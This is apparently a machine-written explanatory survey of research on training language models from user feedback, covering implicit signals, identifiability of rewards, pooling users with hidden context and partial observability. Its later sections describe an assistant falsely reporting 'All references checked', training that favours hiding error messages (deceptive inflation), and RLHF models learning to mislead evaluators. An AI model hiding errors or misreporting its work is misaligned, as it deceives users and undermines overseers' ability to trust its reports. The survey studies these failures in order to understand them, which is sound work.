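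A million conversations are too many to read by hand, so developers use a language model to find the feedback, and the model makes mistakes. In the set that Don-Yehiya and colleagues labelled by hand, their model flagged 134 cases, of which 58 were correct, and missed another 43 real ones. In the harder task of labelling every message in a conversation, the best method Liu and colleagues tried found 36 percent of the feedback, and 39 percent of what it flagged was not feedback.

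Some of these mistakes are debatable. One user asked a model how it worked and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The program treated the second question as a sign that the first answer had left something out, while the human annotator saw it as a new question, and only the user knows which it was.

### Is this feedback too noisy to learn from?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted about 174,000 pieces of feedback, with roughly 15 negative for each positive. They trained three small language models on 8,448 answers that users had approved of. For each model, a human judge compared 100 pairs of answers and preferred the trained version to the original in 69 to 81.5 percent of them. However, the original models had not been trained to hold conversations, so training them on ordinary conversations might have produced much of the gain without any feedback.

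Liu and colleagues ran a test that separates these effects. They used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to write new answers to requests that had drawn a complaint. In one version it saw only the original request, and in the other it also saw the first answer and the user's complaint. They then trained smaller models on the new answers. If complaints contain useful information, the second version should give better results.

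The outcome depended on the test. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, using the complaint improved scores in three of four combinations of model and data source. For one model, the score rose from 6.38 to 6.86. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests from real users, scores fell in all four combinations, in one case from 51.7 to 31.8. KTO, applied to the answers that users had praised or criticised, also gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes may make a model worse at following clear instructions.

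Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the conclusion that such feedback is inherently too noisy. They asked models to revise flawed answers with and without the user's feedback. On 1,000 examples from real conversations, feedback raised the share of revisions that fixed the problem from 70 to 89 percent for a large model and from 26 to 53 percent for a small one. They also planted errors in 500 good answers, such as reversing cause and effect, and had a language model write the feedback. On these answers, the large model's success rate rose from 86 to 96 percent when the feedback explained the solution. In a smaller test, feedback that said only that the answer was wrong raised the rate to about 90 percent.

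The researchers then took the cases in which only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem, and had a strong language model judge which revision was better or declare a tie. With real conversations, it chose the revision that solved the problem in 34 percent of the large model's cases and 54 percent of the small model's. The revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, which seem to have influenced the judge's choices. This could partly explain the earlier disappointing results, since Liu and colleagues also used language models to score their answers.

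The evidence from real conversations is weaker than it looks. A revision counted as successful if another language model rated it as addressing the user's feedback, which favors the model that was given the feedback. Human checkers agreed well with these ratings on the planted errors (0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but much less on real feedback (0.24). The planted errors are therefore better evidence that feedback helps, though the feedback on them was synthetic and clearer than much of what people type.

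Another reason useful comments can make poor training data is that many are personal. In the 2026 study, a language model judged that only 47.9 percent of the real feedback would apply to everyone who made the same request. A personal comment might come from someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. A model trained to give the vegan recipe in response to the original request would give most other people a worse answer.

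The experiments make a good case for using a complaint to repair the answer it refers to, but a weaker one for training on complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to training, but they only revised answers and didn't train a model. Nobody has yet shown that a better judge would reverse the losses on WildBench. Training methods that build on user messages (covered in a later section) have to separate the personal half of the feedback from the rest.

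### What mouse and eye movements add

Nearly all users do something with an answer, even though most don't comment on it. Chang and colleagues recorded 59 paid workers during 1,336 conversations about topics they had chosen from a list. The workers asked at least three questions per topic and rated the answers. Meanwhile, a website logged the mouse's position and used the webcam to estimate where they were looking, about ten times a second. In 695 of the tasks, the workers saw answers from two language models side by side and chose between them.

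Reward models that used only the text predicted these choices with about 55 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A classifier that also used mouse and gaze data reached 64 percent. This probably overstates the gain a little, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested the classifier on. Even so, how people read an answer seems to contain information about their preference that the text doesn't.

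Removing the mouse data hurt the predictions more than removing the gaze data, but this doesn't mean that people point at what they like. With long answers, readers had to move the mouse into the text box to scroll, so it followed their eyes closely. With short answers, mouse and gaze were only weakly related, and the classifier relied more on gaze. People also read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one. Some workers went back and forth, and others barely read the answer. A long pause over a paragraph could therefore mean interest, confusion or just a lot of text.

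The workers also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation, while a student with a deadline can close the window after five seconds. The classifier predicts which answer a person will say she prefers, which may not be the one that serves her better.

### Correcting for users who don't react

Clicks and copies are hard to use as training data for two statistical reasons. The first is *missing negatives*. Copying an answer suggests approval, but no action signals disapproval. A user who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it, or may have enjoyed it and moved on. The second is a form of *selection bias* in which users respond more readily in some situations than in others. People often copy a good answer to a factual question into their notes, but they rarely copy a good reply in a casual conversation.

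Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a correction called ImplicitRM. It treats a copy as the product of two hidden facts:

Y = Y* × T

Y is 1 if the user copied the answer and 0 if not. Y* is 1 if she liked it, and T is 1 if she was ready to act on her opinion. This gives four groups, of which the developer can recognise only one:

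| | Ready to act (T = 1) | Not ready to act (T = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Liked the answer (Y* = 1) | copies it | doesn't copy it |
| Disliked the answer (Y* = 0) | doesn't copy it | doesn't copy it |

Let p be the probability that a user likes a given answer and t the probability that she is ready to act. If she doesn't copy it, the probability that she liked it anyway is

p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

Suppose that 70 percent of users like an answer to a factual question and that 80 percent are ready to act. Then 56 percent copy it, and 32 percent of those who don't copy it (0.14/0.44) still like it. If 70 percent also like a reply in a casual conversation but only 10 percent are ready to act, then 7 percent copy it, and 68 percent of those who don't copy it still like it. A developer who took every missing copy as a dislike would conclude that the first answer was eight times as popular as the second,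 although users liked both equally.

ImplicitRM trains two networks, one to estimate p and one to estimate t, both from the text of the request and the answer. In each round, it uses the current estimates to calculate the probability that an uncopied answer belongs to each of the three possible groups. It then updates both networks as if those probabilities were correct. The uncopied reply in the casual conversation would count as 68 percent of a positive example and 32 percent of a negative one. The network for p becomes the reward model.

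Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets of rated answers by hiding the ratings and simulating whether users copied each answer. A reward model that treated every missing copy as a dislike explained 12, 15 and 55 percent of the variation in the true ratings, while ImplicitRM explained 31, 52 and 79 percent. The advantage was largest when few satisfied users copied the answer and small when almost all of them did, because treating missing copies as dislikes then caused few errors.

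The simulation doesn't test the example that motivates the method. The probability that a simulated user was ready to act depended on whether the answer was good, not on whether it was the kind of text that people copy. The results show that the correction can recover hidden approval under those artificial conditions, but not how well it would work with copies by real users.

The correction also depends on assumptions that can't be checked from the copy data alone. It treats every copy as approval, so the student counts as satisfied even if she copies a paragraph to show a friend how bad it is. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, giving accidental clicks as an example. The method also assumes that, for a given request and answer, liking the answer and being ready to act are independent. A hidden user state can easily break this assumption. An hour before her deadline, the student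 may be both easier to please and quicker to copy whatever she gets.

ImplicitRM is mathematically guaranteed to learn without bias only if its probabilities for the four groups are correct, and those probabilities depend on the preferences it is trying to learn. The copies alone determine only the product of p and t. If 7 percent of users copy an answer, perhaps 70 percent liked it and 10 percent were ready to act, or perhaps 10 percent liked it and 70 percent were ready to act. Both explanations fit the copies equally well because p and t are interchangeable in the equations, so a developer needs other evidence to tell a popular answer from an unpopular one.

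## Why can opposite rewards explain the same reactions?

Even if every user rated every answer, a harmful answer could get higher ratings than a helpful one. Suppose many students ask an assistant when a treaty was signed. Half get a hedged answer that gives the right year and adds that some books use the year of ratification. The other half get a confident answer that gives the wrong year. The hedged answer gets a thumbs-up from 60 percent of its readers and the confident one from 72 percent. The developer hasn't looked up the year and sees only these percentages.

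Perhaps the confident answer is better and users can tell. In that case the year is right, the remark about ratification is clutter, and the confident answer has the higher true reward. But the same percentages could arise if the confident answer contains an error that 80 percent of users can't spot. Suppose those users approve of the confident answer 90 percent of the time, the rest spot the error and never approve (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72), and both groups approve of the hedged answer 60 percent of the time. Users who can judge the answers then favour the hedged one by 60 percent to 0, and the hedged answer has the higher true reward.

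More ratings of the same kind don't help, because each new rating of the confident answer has a 72 percent chance of being positive under either explanation. A developer who initially thinks one explanation is three times as likely as the other should still think so after a million ratings. Statisticians call this a failure of *identifiability*. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) explains that a quantity is identifiable if the exact probabilities of the observations would determine it, leaving aside the practical difficulties of estimation. Here the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.72, and they don't determine which answer is better.

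### Data that would settle the question

The developer needs observations to which the two explanations give different probabilities:

| Observation | If the confident answer is better | If most users miss its error |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the confident answer among all users | 72% | 72% |
| Approval among historians who know the treaty | about 72% | 0% |
| Approval after users have looked up the year | about 72% or higher | close to 0% |
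| Teachers who correct the year in students' essays | few | many |

A few ratings from historians would be enough to tell the opposite rewards apart. If the confident answer is better and historians rate it as other users do, the chance that five historians in a row reject it is 0.2 percent (0.28⁵). But the developer has to choose the historians by something other than their ratings, such as a test of their knowledge, because treating whoever rejects the popular answer as an expert would assume the conclusion.

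Historians may also dislike unqualified answers more than students do, even when the answers are correct. Asking ordinary users to look up the year and rate the answer again avoids this problem, because it compares the same people before and after they know the facts. Teachers' corrections are slower, and they are less reliable because teachers miss errors too. The corrections are still informative if the developer randomly assigns the answers to students, so that the two groups are otherwise alike.

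### Preferences and mistakes

The treaty example is a small case of a general problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer a person's reward from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, illustrate it with a poker game. Alice has a full house that only four tens can beat, but Bob has been playing as if he had them. She calls instead of folding. If she wants money, she calls because she has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win a big pot, she calls because his confidence makes her expect to lose. Her call fits both rewards, even though they are exact opposites. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help tell the two rewards apart, just as it helps to see ratings from students who have looked up the year.

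Even that evidence needs interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees at most the behaviour, p(R). They prove that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces exactly what the person does, whatever the reward. This is true even if the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation. Asking her what she wants doesn't solve the problem, because her reply is more behaviour and someone has to assume it is truthful.

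One might hope to exclude such contrived planners by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward. Three absurd accounts of a person turn out to be among the simplest:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| nothing | she does what she does regardless |
| exactly what she does in every situation | she always takes the best option |
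| the opposite of what she does in every situation | she always takes the worst option |

Each account needs little more than a description of her behaviour. The middle row resembles taking every thumbs-up at face value, since it assumes she makes no mistakes. A realistic account also needs a description of which mistakes she makes and how large they are. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people offer for an item, and the effect appears to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann use such cases to argue that realistic accounts are more complex than the absurd ones, but they present this as a conjecture.

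They do prove that simplicity can't tell a realistic account from its mirror image. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

A student who wants an accurate essay and chooses fairly sensibly behaves exactly like one who wants an inaccurate essay and consistently works against her own wishes. The second description is only slightly longer, because it just adds a minus sign to her reward and another to how she acts on it.

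The same ambiguity makes manipulation hard to detect. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. They define overriding someone's preferences as putting her in a situation where her behaviour serves her reward badly. An observer can apply this definition only after deciding what her reward is, and her purchases aren't enough to determine that.

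People still work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. These assumptions can't be learned from behaviour alone, so a developer has to add them.

### How much an assumption about choice can restore

A widely used assumption is that people usually choose what is better for them and sometimes slip. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that it can cover many kinds of behaviour towards robots, from giving a demonstration to switching the machine off. They treat each act as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed the options. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it continue, so the robot learns that stopping was better than what it was about to do.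 The probability of choosing option c is

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

Here ψ(c) is the robot behaviour that option c stands for, and the sum runs over all the options. The number β measures how reliably the person chooses. When β is 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best option. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every choice.

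Thumbs ratings fit this scheme if a thumbs-up stands for what the assistant did and a thumbs-down for what the user had expected. Jeon and colleagues choose this reading because experiments found that people reward and punish relative to their expectations. With β = 1, a user gives an answer worth 2 a thumbs-up 73 percent of the time if she expected an answer worth 1, but only 27 percent of the time if she expected one worth 3. Her ratings could therefore fall because the assistant has taught her to expect better answers.

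The formula gives a single ranking for the treaty question. If β is 1 and everyone expects the same, 60 percent approval puts the hedged answer 0.41 above expectations, and 72 percent puts the confident answer 0.94 above. The mirror image from Armstrong and Mindermann would require a negative β, meaning that people tend to choose what is worse for them. The modest and usually sensible assumption that β is positive excludes it.

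The formula gives the wrong answer if most students miss the error. It allows for random slips, which are more common when two options have similar value, but it never predicts that the worse option will be more popular than the better one. A false belief shared by most users can make the worse option more popular. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong model of the person can lead a robot to infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

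Combining several reactions can make such an error look well supported. Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of different signals, assuming the signals are independent once the reward is fixed. Suppose a student gives the confident answer a thumbs-up, thanks the assistant and copies the date. If each reaction alone would favour "good answer" by 3 to 1, multiplying these odds gives 27 to 1. But if she did all three because she believed the wrong year, the second and third reactions add almost no evidence to the first.

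A more realistic model would include the user's beliefs as well as her reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines when researchers can recover both from behaviour. It describes a study that inferred what professional tennis players believed about their chances of winning with different serves. The researchers could reasonably assume that servers want to win, and they restricted the form that the beliefs could take. Researchers can instead recover rewards by assuming that people's beliefs are correct, but they then need further restrictions on the rewards.

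For the treaty question, a developer who assumes that students want the right year can check the year against other evidence and conclude that most of them hold a false belief. A developer who assumes that students know the year will conclude that they like the confident answer for good reasons. It is safer to assume what students want from a factual question than from comments on an essay, where some want criticism and others want reassurance.

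Users' beliefs also change. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier work on learning from uncertain or error-prone people assumed that a person's way of acting stays fixed. The paper studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning. A student who learns the right year will start rejecting answers she used to approve of, though she still wants the same thing. A model with a fixed planner would have to treat this as noise or as a change in her preferences.

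### Averaging over hidden states

The partially observed reward-states of Kausik and colleagues put the user's changing internal state into the mathematics. Let sₕ be the text so far at step h of a conversation, aₕ the assistant's next action and uₕ the user's internal state, which can depend on everything before it. Reward and feedback are then

rₕ = r(sₕ, uₕ, aₕ)  
oₕ ~ e(rₕ)

where e is the distribution of the feedback for a given reward. The assistant can choose well without seeing uₕ or rₕ because of a lemma about averages. Suppose that after a certain exchange 70 percent of users are calm and 30 percent are annoyed, and that a joke is worth 0.8 to a calm user and 0.2 to an annoyed one. The joke is then worth 0.62 on average. An assistant that sees only the conversation has to treat all these users alike, so it can use 0.62 as the value of the joke and ignore the internal states behind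 it.

The proof applies this reasoning at every step, since the expected total reward is the sum of the expected rewards at each step. Once the visible history is fixed, the only uncertain part of a step's reward is the current internal state. Averaging over that state doesn't change the expected total for any policy that uses only the visible history. But the lemma assumes the rewards are already known, and a developer has to learn them from feedback.

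Kausik and colleagues prove that learning is possible under further assumptions. One of their algorithms, POR-UCRL, tracks all the models that fit the feedback so far and follows the policy that looks best under the most favourable of them. Its total loss compared with the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of conversations, so the guaranteed average loss per conversation halves when the number of conversations quadruples. The algorithm also avoids learning separately about every possible history. With ten combinations of state and action at each of ten steps, there would be ten billion histories.

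The framework also shows why an assistant needs to remember the conversation. In one constructed example, the best policy is to take one action until a certain signal appears, then the other from then on. A policy based only on the current step can't account for whether the signal has already appeared, so it gets at most three quarters of the available reward. Another example, a combination lock, shows the value of feedback during a task. Finding a four-digit code takes at most 40 attempts if the lock clicks after each correct digit, but may take 10,000 if the only feedback is whether the lock opens at the end.

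But the guarantees assume that feedback depends only on the reward, which is the point in dispute. If most students miss the error in the confident answer, their thumbs-up depends on what they know as well as on how well the answer served them. Because *r* stands for satisfaction in this framework, an assistant could meet the guarantees by learning to satisfy students with the wrong year. The mathematics would be correct, but more conversations would only make the assistant give the wrong year more consistently.

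The learning guarantees, unlike the averaging lemma, also assume that the visible conversation fully determines the user's internal state. Under this assumption, two students who have typed the same words must be in the same state, even if one knows the treaty and the other doesn't.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) treats the user's beliefs, goals and feelings as a hidden state and gives the reward model the assistant's estimated belief state, which describes what that hidden state might be. An exact belief state lets the model distinguish histories that end in the same observation. Whether an estimated one improves the reward estimate depends on its accuracy and on the available preference data. Errors can also grow as the assistant updates its belief state each turn, so the paper's guarantee requires a condition on how users change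 and what they reveal, which limits these errors.

### Pooling different users

Developers usually train one reward model on many people's judgements, so the model has to merge judgements from users whose hidden states differ. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, mood, mistakes or instructions.

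Suppose 70 percent of users value a brief answer at 1 and a long one at 0.9, while the other 30 percent value the brief answer at 0 and the long one at 1. If each user picks the answer she values more, the brief one wins 70 percent of comparisons. A reward model of the kind used for InstructGPT would score it about 0.85 points higher. But the brief answer's average value is only 0.70, while the long one's is 0.93. The comparisons show which answer each user prefers but not how strongly, so they don't show that most users have only a slight preference.

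Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less often. Most users gain a little, but low-income students lose information they need to pay for college.

Unlimited comparisons wouldn't reveal the problem. The two populations below produce identical choices, but the answer with the higher average value differs:

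| Population | 70% of users value brief / long at | 30% of users value brief / long at | Choose brief | Average value of brief / long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most users barely prefer brief | 1 / 0.9 | 0 / 1 | 70% | 0.70 / 0.93 |
| Most users strongly prefer brief | 1 / 0 | 0.9 / 1 | 70% | 0.97 / 0.30 |

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, for any method of turning comparisons into a reward, there is some population for which the reward ranks answers differently than their average value across that population would.

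Their proof assumes that a user with a given hidden context always picks the answer she values more. Noisier choices can reveal how much people care. In the first population, if everyone followed the formula from Jeon and colleagues with β = 1, the majority would pick the brief answer only 52 percent of the time and the minority 27 percent, so the long answer would win about 55 percent of all comparisons. With β = 10, the brief answer would win again, with 51 percent. Interpreting noisy choices correctly therefore requires knowing how inconsistent people are.

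With more than two answers, reward models rank them by a version of the *Borda count*, a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if developers compare all pairs equally often, an answer's rank depends on its average chance of winning against the alternatives, so the ranking can change with which other answers are in the data. Suppose a developer adds two padded versions of the long answer. Everyone likes them less than the long answer, but the 30 percent of users who prefer the long answer to the brief one also prefer the padded versions to the brief one. The brief answer wins 70 percent of its comparisons with each of the other three. The long answer wins 30 percent of its comparisons with the brief one and all of its comparisons with the padded versions, for an average of 77 percent. The long answer now ranks first, although users' preferences haven't changed.

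The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 70 percent pretended to prefer the padded versions to the long answer, the long answer's average would fall to 30 percent and the brief answer would rank first again.

Pooling is harmless in some cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model ranks answers by their average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each answer independently, and the distribution of that variation has no unusual gaps. Ordinary lapses of attention might meet these conditions, but shared ignorance of a date doesn't, because it raises the ratings of answers that get that date wrong.

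Asking users for scores instead of comparisons would recover the average value if everyone used the same scale. But *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* describes two people who rank three films in the same order, one with scores of 1, 4 and 7 and the other with 7, 8 and 9. Averaging their scores would give the first person more influence over the ranking. Average value also isn't always the right goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it can be dangerous to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences.

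An even split between two answers can mean that half the users firmly prefer each one, or that everyone is indifferent and clicks at random because the page requires a choice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that anonymous two-way choices can't separate such cases, whatever the estimation method. The paper also identifies which additions to the data would recover which distinctions. For example, a "no preference" button would help to separate indifference from firm but opposing preferences, provided that indifferent users clicked it.

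A developer can at least look for signs of hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score. In their data, some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but the models' input did not include which criterion each rater had used. In one version of the method, the text explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 percent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent for the combined data. The drop correctly indicated that the input was missing something important.

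They used these distributions to avoid answers that some raters might consider very bad. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25 percent of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Judging each answer by the lowest 1 percent of its distribution reduced this to 13 percent in the best version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 percent. The same rule would probably favour the hedged answer about the treaty, because the students who know the year strongly reject the confident one. But it could also reject a correct answer that a misinformed minority hates, because the distribution doesn't show which users are right.

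### Inferring what type of user is asking

A developer can try to infer which type each user belongs to instead of merging users. Wan and colleagues describe several such methods. Variational preference learning, from Poddar and colleagues in 2024, infers a hidden description of each user and gives it to the reward model. PAL represents each user as a point in a shared space of preferences. PReF treats each person's reward as a weighted sum of common components and estimates the weights from answers to about ten questions.

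An assistant that is unsure of a user's type can average the reward over its current belief. In the population that barely prefers brief answers, let q be the probability the assistant assigns to the user being in the majority. The expected reward is then q for the brief answer and 1 − 0.1q for the long one, so the assistant should write the brief answer only if q is above about 0.91. A weak guess that the user likes brevity isn't enough, because a wrong guess loses ten times as much reward with a minority user as with a majority user. The assistant needs to know the reward values to calculate this, and comparisons alone may not reveal them.

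Most of these methods also need feedback from each user in advance, which a new user hasn't given. Wan and colleagues avoid this with their curiosity reward, but only for types that stay fixed. They also note that training data contain more examples from some groups than others, so a model can score well by serving the majority without ever learning what the minority wants. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* reports that, as of 2022, researchers didn't fully understand when comparisons determine the types in a population, even for the standard formula that turns reward differences into probabilities.

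Linking several ratings from the same person helps to find groups. Suppose each student rates two confident answers with wrong dates, and approval of one answer doesn't affect a student's chance of approving the other. If every student has a 72 percent chance of approving each answer, 52 percent will approve of both. If instead the same 20 percent spot both errors and disapprove, while the others each have a 90 percent chance of approving each answer, 65 percent will approve of both (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9). Anonymous single ratings would be 72 percent positive in either case.

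The linked ratings would still not show why the minority is critical. Those students may know the dates, or they may just dislike a blunt tone. A method that treats each type's approval as its true reward would give the minority hedged answers and everyone else confident ones. If the minority does know the dates, overall approval would rise from 72 to 84 percent (90 percent from the majority and 60 percent from the minority), but four out of five students would still get the wrong year.

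## What happens when the user cannot see what the assistant did?

The students who approved of a wrong date had read the whole answer, but when an assistant can open files, search the web and run programs, a user may see very little of what she is judging. A student might ask it to check the twelve references in her essay against the original articles. The assistant opens seven, three fail to load, and it never tries the other two. Then it writes "All references checked". The student doesn't see the tool calls, the error messages or the articles, so if she gives a thumbs-up, she is rating what she believes the assistant did. She won't hear about a wrong page number unless a teacher notices it.

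*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when developers train on such ratings. In its model, the assistant sees everything relevant and the person giving feedback sees only part of it, which reverses the usual POMDP.

### Rating what seems to have happened

Let s be everything that happened during a task, step by step. Its *return* G(s) is the total true reward over those steps. The user sees only O(s), such as a log. From this she forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)), a probability for each course of events s′ that could lie behind the log, and she judges the task by the average return of those possibilities:

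G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

When she compares two logs, she usually picks the one with the higher G_obs, with the same kind of random slips as in the formula from Jeon and colleagues. Ordinary RLHF treats her choices as judgements of s itself. With unlimited data, its reward model therefore learns G_obs instead of G, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest

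J_obs(π) = the average of G_obs(s) over everything π might do

The user would want the policy with the highest J(π), the average of the true return G(s). Lang and colleagues show that DPO, which has no separate reward model, has the same problem.

To compare the two quantities, let E⁺(π) be the average amount by which the user overestimates the return, counting 0 whenever she doesn't, and let E⁻(π) be the same for underestimation. Then

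J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

Better work raises J_obs, but so does anything that makes the user overestimate more or underestimate less. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with the one that has the highest true return, J. In *deceptive inflation*, the user overestimates more than she would with the best policy, and J_obs is higher. In *overjustification*, she underestimates less than she would with the best policy, but J is lower because the assistant gives up some of it to make its work visible. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends the weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

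They prove that, if the same events always produce the same log, at least one of these failures must occur whenever training on the ratings favors a suboptimal policy over an optimal one. Because the favored policy has a higher J_obs than the optimal policy but a lower J, the equation above implies that its E⁺ − E⁻ is larger, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. Under their definition, an assistant deceives if it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. This requires no intent, and training can select for it.

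### A hidden error message

In one example, an assistant installs graphics drivers, which earns 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, software for running calculations on a graphics card. Success earns 10 more points and failure loses 5. The assistant can also try this with error messages switched off. A hidden failure loses an extra *r* points, because the user would rather know about it.

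Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and *r* is 1. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the user thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped after installing the drivers (a return of 1) and that it hid a failure (a return of 1 − 5 − 1 = −5). She therefore rates the log at the average, −2. A failure that appears in the log has a return of −4, so hiding it lowers the actual return by 1 but raises her rating by 2.

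| After installing the drivers | True return (J) | Return as it looks to the user (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

The last row averages a success, worth 11, with a hidden failure, which is worth −5 but looks like −2 to the user. Training therefore favors hiding errors, and the 1.5-point gap between the apparent and true averages is deceptive inflation. Training favors logging errors only if the user thinks the probability that a silent log hides a failure is above 5/(5 + r), which is 83 percent here. In simulations, the trained policy switched between hiding and logging errors where the theory predicted.

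A user can be too suspicious. Suppose the installation works only 10 percent of the time and the user is 90 percent sure that silence conceals a failure. The assistant should stop after the drivers, for a return of 1, but the user would see a silent log and estimate the return at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA in full view has a return of −2.5, which the user estimates correctly, so training favors the visible attempt. This is overjustification, because the assistant makes an attempt that will probably fail only to show that it isn't hiding one.

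Training can also go wrong when the user is too trusting. In another example, a software package installs silently unless the assistant asks for a long log, which the user would rather not read. If she is 90 percent sure that silence means success, training favours skipping the installation, because doing nothing looks 4.5 points better than it is. If she is only 10 percent sure, training favours printing the long log.

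The gap between J_obs and J would disappear if the user knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly. If the assistant always hid errors, she would recognise every silent log as a failure and value hiding at its true 3 points. Lang and colleagues consider these assumptions about the user unrealistic.

### Differences that leave no trace in the ratings

A developer might try to correct for the user's limited view by working out what she believed when she gave each rating. Lang and colleagues ask how far this could go if the developer knew B exactly and had unlimited ratings. The ratings depend on the true return only through the averages in G_obs. Take any change D to the return that averages out to zero for every log o the user might see:

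Σ B(s′ | o) · D(s′) = 0

Adding D to the true return does not change any rating. The *ambiguity* is the set of all changes to the return that have this property and could come from assigning different rewards to individual states.

A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. Both cases have a true return of 11. If the user thinks they are equally likely, her ratings show only that their average is 11. Returns of 1 with error messages on and 21 with them off would fit her ratings equally well. A developer whose system inferred these returns would get an assistant that hides errors, even with a perfect model of the user. In a simulation with the 50 percent probabilities used above, a system that knew the user's beliefs still learned to hide errors.

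The ambiguity disappears when zero is the only change that satisfies the equation for every log. The ratings then determine the return up to a constant. This always happens when the user sees everything, and sometimes when she doesn't. In the example of the silent package, we can infer the value of stopping before the installation from other logs, which contain the same steps. Suppose this value is 1, the user assigns a 10 percent probability to a silent success, and her ratings imply a value of 1.5 for the silent log. A silent success must then be worth 6, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5.

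If the user's ratings leave no ambiguity about the return, a slightly wrong model of the user's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return. In four simulated settings where ordinary RLHF chose a suboptimal policy, taking the user's beliefs into account produced the best policy in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because the ratings had left the return ambiguous. Real users would be much harder to model, since nobody assigns a probability to every possible history of a computer. The researchers therefore suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that matter to them.

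### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Users can also miss what is in plain view because they have no time to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how RLHF affects people who are short of time. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

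The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, which roughly matched how the students checked programs. The table compares judgements before and after RLHF. Its last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

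| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Mistaken judgements | Wrong answers accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. In the first setting, evaluators did worse than chance. Evaluators tried at least as hard as before, since they used the full three minutes in the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs. The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programs were harder to read, so the students relied on their own few tests, which faulty programs often passed. When the researchers trained models on actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and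 wrong answers misled people much less.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that the training set-up made this result almost inevitable. GPT-4o classified 86 to 88 percent of the questions as unanswerable from the short excerpts that the reading model received. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

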